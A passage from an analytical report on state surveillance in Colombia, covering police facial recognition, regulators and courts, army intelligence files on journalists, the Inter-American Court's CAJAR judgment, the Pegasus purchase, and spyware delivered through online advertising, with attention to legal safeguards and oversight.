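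The authorities have also targeted football supporters. Prieto Otálora reports that they installed 100 cameras at the 2024 Colombian league final to detect people with criminal records. Fundación Karisma considers facial recognition in stadiums discriminatory because it presumes that supporters need closer watching than other people. The authorities could answer that a stadium has a clear perimeter and that some supporters are banned by name, so the watch list could be short and relevant. But a criminal record is a much broader criterion, because it includes people who have served their sentences and have no ban. Sáenz and Spanger found the same confusion in SIVIT's list of "convicted persons".

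On the eve of the national strike of November 2019, the police told the press that a helicopter with facial recognition would fly over Bogotá to identify violent protesters. Fundación Karisma found no evidence that anyone was prosecuted as a result and thinks the aim was to deter people from marching. If the announcement kept people at home, it harmed the right to protest even if the helicopter never identified a face. Prieto Otálora reports, without citing a source, that the police admitted using facial recognition on protesters that year. That claim may be based on the helicopter announcement, but this is only a guess.

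Karisma writes in the inventory that facial recognition has no preventive purpose because it can only identify offenders afterwards. That is broadly true of an ABIS search on a recorded image, but a live camera that recognises a wanted murderer at a turnstile may prevent his next crime. Karisma also claims that the technology fails more often on women, older people and racialised people. This may not be true of every product, because error rates differ greatly between them. An audit of the software the police use would show whether it has this problem.

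The best evidence in Prieto Otálora's thesis that facial recognition improves security comes from Argentina. The city government of Buenos Aires credited its live system with the capture of 1,743 fugitives, compared with six captures reported from the TransMilenio pilot. Neither figure shows how many the police would have found anyway. She also lists cases in which Clearview was used to identify the dead and suspected Russian infiltrators in Ukraine, people who stormed the US Capitol in 2021, and people involved in child exploitation cases. These are serious uses, and opponents would probably find child exploitation the hardest to dismiss. But they are a better argument for supervised access for defined crimes than for general licences with no published purpose.

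### Regulators and courts

Colombia's data protection authority, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), fined the online marketplace Mercado Libre 214 million pesos for requiring users to undergo facial recognition to access their accounts. It also ordered the company to stop the practice, delete the data and offer another way to log in, according to the OECD's *Mercado Libre Fined for Illegal Facial Recognition Requirement in Colombia* (2025). The introduction to Universidad Externado's *Biometria bajo la lupa* (2025), the record of a seminar on the case, says that online commerce has made identity checks almost essential, but emphasizes that biometric data are sensitive.

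Mercado Libre used facial recognition to verify its customers' identities, which is the milder use of the technology. The police use it to identify unknown people from a database that nobody can leave, yet the SIC has much less power over them. Article 23 of Law 1581 lets the SIC fine private parties up to 2,000 monthly minimum wages, suspend their data processing and close operations that handle sensitive data. It cannot impose these penalties on public authorities. If it suspects that one has broken the law, it must refer the matter to the Procuraduría, the office that disciplines public officials.

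Article 21 lets the SIC investigate and order the measures needed to protect habeas data, including access, correction and deletion. It does not limit those orders to companies, so the SIC can also act against the state. However, the police can invoke the exemption for security and intelligence databases, and people cannot complain about a search unless they know it happened. The SIC could also look into Clearview, which can be fined because it is a private company, but it would first have to show that Colombian law applies to a firm that collects and stores the images abroad.

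Secrecy also makes these searches hard to challenge in court. Any Colombian can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right through a *tutela*, a fast constitutional action, but someone whose face came up in an ABIS or Clearview search that led nowhere will normally never find out. Karisma's notification duty would tell people about such a search, so they could challenge it in court. The Constitutional Court's 2012 judgment on cameras in public space, on which Karisma relies, deals with watching and recording people. It does not settle whether the police may match a recorded face against the civil registry or the internet.

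A face search in Buenos Aires led to the wrongful detention of Guillermo Ibarrola. Two Argentine rights groups, CELS and Fundación Vía Libre, went to court to have the facial recognition system suspended. Prieto Otálora writes that a judge suspended it indefinitely, although the city pointed to its 1,743 captures, and that the parties later agreed to draw up a plan for an audit to supervise its use. Despite those captures, the city still had to show that it controlled the system properly.

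## Profiling by intelligence services

A face search identifies a person, while a profile also records whom she meets, what she thinks and where she goes. Colombia's military, police and civilian intelligence agencies were compiling files on lawyers and other critics of the government well before facial recognition reached Bogotá's buses.

### How a profile is built

An investigator can start profiling someone with a single detail, such as a mobile number or an identity card number. In an army operation that the magazine Semana exposed in 2020, officers received mobile numbers, email accounts and an order to investigate, and only later realised whom they were watching, according to IFEX, an international network of free-expression groups. *State Intelligence Gathering on the Internet and Social Media* (Camacho-Gutiérrez, Ospina-Celis and Upegui-Mejía, 2023) describes how the army obtained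 a journalist's identity card number and used it to search public databases. Her polling place, vehicle records and traffic fines revealed her home address and the routes she drove.

The army also used social media to identify the contacts of people it was investigating. It went through a New York Times correspondent's Twitter account to identify his followers, their home countries and the people he talked to most, and then read some of the followers' own posts. It compiled profiles of a photojournalist's closest Facebook contacts and collected the location attached to every photograph she had posted on Instagram. A file on one person can therefore quickly lead to files on people nobody had ordered the army to investigate.

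Intelligence services use intercepted communications and informants to learn what people do not publish. Between 2003 and 2005, a secret group called G3 worked inside the DAS, a now-defunct civilian intelligence agency under the president. Its members tapped telephones, read email and faxes, followed people and photographed their homes. They had sources close to their targets and planned to infiltrate the targets' bodyguards. The resulting files covered money, travel, habits and weaknesses, and some included psychological profiles.

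Most of these details are harmless on their own but become dangerous when combined. Camacho-Gutiérrez and colleagues report that both the Constitutional Court and the SIC, the data protection authority, require express authorisation before anyone cross-checks databases in this way. Combined data can also lead to wrong inferences. For example, a reporter who covers guerrillas will have guerrillas among her contacts, and a map of her network cannot show why. Staying offline may not help, since one intelligence expert told the researchers that a lack of information about someone can itself become a reason for suspicion.

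### The army files of 2020

Semana published its investigation *Las carpetas secretas* ("The secret files") on 1 May 2020. The army had monitored more than 130 people, including more than 30 Colombian and foreign journalists, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Colombian military monitored local, international journalists, Semana reports* (2020). The others included human rights defenders, trade unionists and members of Congress.

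Some of the colonels and generals responsible replied that the information came from open sources. A senior official of the DNI, the current civilian intelligence agency, rejected this defence, telling Semana that a report compiled from public data is still intelligence and needs a purpose. But IFEX reports that the files also contained excerpts from messaging apps, which are not normally open to the public. It adds that in 2019 the army's intelligence command bought Invisible Man, a Spanish platform that can install malware on a hacked device.

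The Procuraduría General de la Nación, which disciplines public officials, took five years to decide the case. Its ruling (2025) lists 13 soldiers under investigation, from a corporal to a major general. *Office of the Inspector General sanctions nine Army members* (2025), a statement by the Colombian press freedom foundation FLIP, reports that nine of them were held responsible for a serious disciplinary offence. The offence was ordering, coordinating or carrying out unjustified open-source intelligence work on journalists, so the officers' main defence failed.

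No known column by Botero discusses the army files. Fundación Karisma, Article 19, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International used Colombia's record of abuse in their *Escrito de Amici Curiae* (2022), a friend-of-the-court brief to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. They argued, among other things, that Colombia's 2013 intelligence law has not prevented illegal interception. An earlier report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) describes systematic abuses between 2003 and 2008, when intelligence services persecuted and watched journalists and members of opposition parties.

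The state abolished the DAS and Congress passed a law, yet within a few years the army was compiling similar files. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a future tool will be safe because a new agency runs it or new rules apply to it. Software also makes abuse easier. G3 needed people to follow its targets, but an analyst at a desk can now collect much of the same information.

One limit of this argument is that the known cases cannot show what share of intelligence work is abusive, because scandals become public while most successful operations stay secret. Colombia has also punished some of those responsible, including former DAS officials convicted in criminal courts. But secrecy hides abuses as well as successes, and journalists rather than official supervisors prompted the investigations in both scandals.

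### What the intelligence law permits

Law 1621 of 2013 gave Colombian intelligence its first clear legal framework. It covers the army, navy, air force, police, the DNI and the state's financial intelligence unit, and lets them gather information by "technical" and "open" means to protect national security, the constitutional order and fundamental rights. The law does not define those means, but the police and the DNI take them to include the internet and social media. It does not allow agencies to target people for their political opinions or human rights work, so the files of 2020 were illegal under its terms.

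No judge approves an ordinary intelligence operation. It must fit the priorities of a secret National Intelligence Plan, and a superior of the ordering officer checks that it is lawful, suitable and proportionate. Each agency writes its own manuals. Camacho-Gutiérrez and colleagues found that the army's manual provides for open-source intelligence but sets no specific limits on it and does not mention social media.

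Review afterwards is also weak. Every agency has a data protection centre that is supposed to remove unlawfully collected information, but people cannot use it to see or correct their own files. The SIC must refer breaches by public bodies to the Procuraduría. But when the researchers asked the Procuraduría whether it checks that intelligence agencies follow data protection principles, it replied that it "does not have the authority to hear this matter", which leaves a serious gap.

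Congress has an intelligence commission, but at the time of the study it had never managed to hold a session because of problems with its members' security clearance. It has met since then. The Dirección Nacional de Inteligencia's press statement of 18 September 2024, *Comunicado a la opinión pública*, refers to an interview given at the end of one of the commission's sessions.

The most disputed part of the law is the distinction between monitoring and interception. An agency that is monitoring scans the radio spectrum for threats for a limited time, without targeting a particular person. Once it singles someone out to listen to their conversations, it is intercepting communications, which requires a warrant and is outside the intelligence agencies' own powers. Under Article 17, monitoring does not count as interception.

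Privacy International's *New historic judgment* calls the monitoring provision ambiguous and argues that it makes mass surveillance possible. Part of the difficulty is that mobile calls and messages also travel by radio, and an agency often cannot tell whether a signal matters until it has captured some of it. The initial capture therefore covers everyone within range, as it does when a camera searches a crowd for one fugitive. The agencies can fairly answer that nobody could find an armed group's radio in the jungle if the law required a name first. That justifies scanning for unknown transmitters, but not storing other people's communications.

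### Dejusticia's study of social media

Camacho-Gutiérrez and colleagues carried out their study for Dejusticia, a Colombian legal research centre. They read laws, judgments and manuals and sent about a dozen information requests to intelligence agencies. They also approached a dozen experts in intelligence and investigative journalism, but only a fifth agreed to an interview. The agencies' written replies are therefore better evidence than the interviews. One expert's rough estimate is that 80% of Colombian intelligence now comes from the internet.

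The replies show that the police have regularly consulted open sources online since at least 2014 and the army since at least 2016. Police intelligence does not restrict itself to a list of websites. The DNI called open sources "virtually unlimited" and said it had no internal guidelines for using them. Both agencies said the general data protection law did not apply to them, and neither explained how it handles sensitive data, such as political views, differently from other information. The researchers conclude that the state treats whatever it can find online as public and free to use.

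Colombia's Supreme Court had already rejected that assumption in a case that did not involve intelligence agencies. President Iván Duque's office had hired a company, Du Brands, which classified Twitter users by their attitude to the government. A critic it had labelled "negative" went to court, and in 2020 the judges held that the presidency could not use his political opinions in this way without his consent, even though his tweets were public. Intelligence agencies do not need consent, but the court's reasoning that published data can remain sensitive applies to them too.

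The police also monitor the internet through what they call "cyber-patrolling", which they class as criminal investigation although it too involves collecting personal information from social media. During the national strike of 2021, several security agencies ran a joint cyber-patrolling post. Fundación Karisma found that the post's legal basis, operating rules and actual activities were unclear. An agency could avoid a strict rule on social media intelligence by describing the same work as patrolling, so any reform would have to cover both.

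Dejusticia's main proposal is to treat sustained monitoring of one person's social media like the interception of her communications, with approval from an independent body. Dejusticia argues that both methods reveal a person's contacts, habits and beliefs, so the safeguards should be similar, though it accepts that people expect more privacy in messages than in posts. An officer should hardly need a judge's permission to read one tweet. The proposal makes more sense for compiling a file, because a person who posts an opinion has not agreed to let the state combine it with her address and her friends' opinions.

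### The CAJAR judgment

The most authoritative ruling on profiling in Colombia concerns the José Alvear Restrepo Lawyers' Collective (CAJAR), a human rights organisation founded around 1980. The Inter-American Court decided the case on 18 October 2023 and notified the parties on 18 March 2024, when it announced the result in *Colombia es responsable internacionalmente por haber ejecutado actividades arbitrarias de inteligencia* (2024).

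The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' official summary of *Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados “José Alvear Restrepo” vs. Colombia* describes how the armed forces, the police and the DAS kept files on CAJAR's members from the 1990s until at least 2005. No public law authorised this work. The Court found that the DAS had political motives and wanted to discredit and neutralise an organisation that criticised the government. Colombian courts had already called G3 a "criminal enterprise".

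State agencies endangered the people they profiled by giving personal information from the files to paramilitary groups. On 13 May 2005 the lawyer Soraya Gutiérrez Argüello received a dismembered doll at home, with a note telling her to take care of her lovely family. She moved house with her daughter because the sender knew where they lived. The Court concluded that DAS officials had carried out the threat or at least planned it.

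The Court also found violations after Law 1621 came into force, but on a different kind of evidence. Colombian prosecutors had told CAJAR that two of its lawyers appeared as targets of digital monitoring in the investigation that followed the 2020 revelations, but refused to give it copies of the case file. When the Inter-American Court asked about the investigation, Colombia refused to provide information, citing secrecy. The judges held the refusal against the state and treated the later surveillance as arbitrary. This finding gives less detail about what the agents did than the DAS documents do, but if courts could not hold such refusals against states, a government could defeat any complaint by classifying the evidence.

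The judgment is especially important for the right to control one's own data, which the Court calls informational self-determination and which closely resembles Colombia's habeas data. The right covers access to personal data that public bodies hold, correction of that data and, where the law allows, its deletion. CAJAR's members had seen parts of their files through official investigations but could not have anything corrected, which the Court found insufficient. In the full judgment, *Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados “José Alvear Restrepo” vs. Colombia* (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, 2023), the Court recognises that the right has limits in intelligence archives and sets out criteria for periodic checks on whether the data are relevant and accurate.

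The Court's conditions for intelligence work resemble the first three parts of Karisma's test: a legal basis, a legitimate aim, and suitability, necessity and proportionality. Privacy International adds that some measures need a judge's authorisation and that journalists and lawyers should have extra protection for their sources and clients. The Court found that Law 1621 and a 2017 decree on purging intelligence files fell short of some of these standards. It ordered Colombia to:

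- amend both the law and the decree;
- create a procedure for people to exercise control over their data in intelligence files;
- rewrite the agencies' manuals and train their staff;
- purge the DAS archives and, where relevant, those of the police and the army, and give people access to their data.

Karisma had asked for several of these things in a 2022 joint brief with three other organisations, when Botero was its director. The Court did not adopt everything in the brief. The four organisations argued that mass surveillance is incompatible with human rights law, and Privacy International regrets that the judges missed the chance to condemn such surveillance strongly.

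Changing the law will take time because it is a statutory law, which has to go through a stricter procedure. The state has taken some related steps since the judgment. Congress's intelligence commission was meeting by September 2024, and the Procuraduría ruled on the army files in 2025. Neither step lets CAJAR's lawyers correct their files.

### Pegasus

On 4 September 2024 President Gustavo Petro announced on television that police intelligence had bought Pegasus in 2021 for 11 million dollars in cash. Pegasus is spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that can take over a phone's camera and microphone and read its documents. Petro said the police, under his predecessor, Duque, had bought it to intercept the communications of political leaders and activists, according to ARY News' *Colombian president slams police purchase of Pegasus spyware* (2024).

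The purchase itself is well supported. *Attorney General Discusses Evidence of Pegasus Presence in Colombia* (Olivares Torres, 2024) reports that the DNI cited an official document from Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and that in November 2024 the attorney general, Luz Adriana Camargo, said she had seen a confidential document and confirmed a payment by the Colombian government. Colombia's ambassador in Washington said the money came from the United States, according to Drop Site News' *The U.S. Bought Pegasus for Colombia With $11 Million in Cash*. Both accounts can be true if Colombian officials handed over American cash.

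It is much less clear whose phones the police entered. Sur's opinion article *Pegasus violación a la soberanía nacional y a los derechos humanos* relays the American account that nobody used Pegasus against politicians or protesters, that its use ended in 2022 and that Duque did not know of the purchase. According to Colombia Reports' *Pegasus* (2026), the acting justice minister, Andrés Idárraga, alleged in January 2026 that the Defence Ministry had used Pegasus on his phone in late 2025, while he was investigating military corruption. If he is right, the spyware was still in use long after 2022.

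The American account is reassuring about who was targeted but troubling about oversight. Law 1621 relies on superiors to check their subordinates, but by this account the police acquired one of the most intrusive surveillance tools without telling the president. An agency also cannot defend the use of Pegasus as monitoring, because an operator has to choose a phone to enter, and reading its owner's messages is interception, which requires a warrant.

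Fundación Karisma's *Comunicado de prensa Pegasus* (2024) traces the story to a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz that March and notes that there seemed to be no proof until Petro spoke. Botero had left Karisma by then, so the statement is not evidence of her views. She has no known column on the purchase.

### Spying through advertisements

Botero has also written about digital advertising as a way into people's phones. Her column of 6 November 2026 on the companies behind it came three weeks after an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. El Espectador tagged the column with the names of Citizen Lab and Discover-Tech, a company at the centre of the investigation.

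Citizen Lab concluded with "high confidence" that attackers had infected at least 45 devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera in 2024 and 2025 with technology from the Israeli spyware company Candiru, according to Vanguardia's *Descubre Citizen Lab que a través de anuncios en internet espiaron* (2026). The advertisements delivered the spyware without the journalists having to click on anything. The surveillance operation attributed to Discover-Tech reached more than 120,000 websites and 75,000 apps, according to La Nación's *Empresa israelí usó anuncios digitales para espiar a usuarios*. ABC Color's *Denuncian espionaje a periodistas con anuncios de internet distribuidos también en España* (2026) says attackers may have used the technique in Spain, Mexico and other countries.

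Spies can use advertising to track people and attack their phones. When a person opens an app, the companies that sell its advertising space often send potential buyers details of her device and its location so that they can bid to show her an advertisement. A company that receives these details can keep them and build a record of her movements. It can also buy the space and use the advertisement to attack her phone, as happened at Al Jazeera.

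A gap in Colombian law could allow the first method. Camacho-Gutiérrez and colleagues define internet intelligence as the use of unrestricted online information, whether free or paid. Under that definition, an agency could buy a person's location records from a broker and argue that it had used an open source, although it could learn almost as much from the records as from following the person. This report has no evidence that a Colombian agency has done so, but a reform limited to interception would not rule it out.

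### Secrecy and oversight

The state has a serious case for secrecy. Armed groups could use a released file to identify and kill an informant, or to learn how the army finds them and change their methods. Even a truthful answer about whether the state has a file on him would help a trafficker. Human rights defenders also need the state to have effective intelligence. The Inter-American Court noted that in the 2010s the dangers to them came increasingly from illegal armed groups in rural areas where the state is weak.

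The joint brief is the closest known thing to an answer from Botero's side. Karisma and its partners want a judge to authorise surveillance beforehand and an independent body to supervise it. They also want the state to notify people it has watched unlawfully, so that those people can have their data corrected or erased. None of this requires disclosing a live operation, since a judge can review a secret request in private. The state can also delay access to data until an investigation is over. Martin Scheinin, a former United Nations special rapporteur whom Camacho-Gutiérrez and colleagues cite, held that letting people see their data at that point is compatible with keeping sources and methods secret.

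Uprimny Yepes, a Colombian jurist who has analysed the CAJAR standards, argues that independent institutions are needed in addition to judicial controls. G3's case illustrates why. A judge reviews only the requests she receives, and officers compiling an illegal file on a political opponent are unlikely to ask for her approval. An inspector with the power to open the archives could find the file without such a request.

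Such an inspector could also check whether the agencies' claims of secrecy are justified. When Dejusticia asked about training in open-source intelligence, the DNI refused to disclose what its course covered, while police intelligence sent its teaching materials. The police response suggests that the DNI could have disclosed more without endangering national security.
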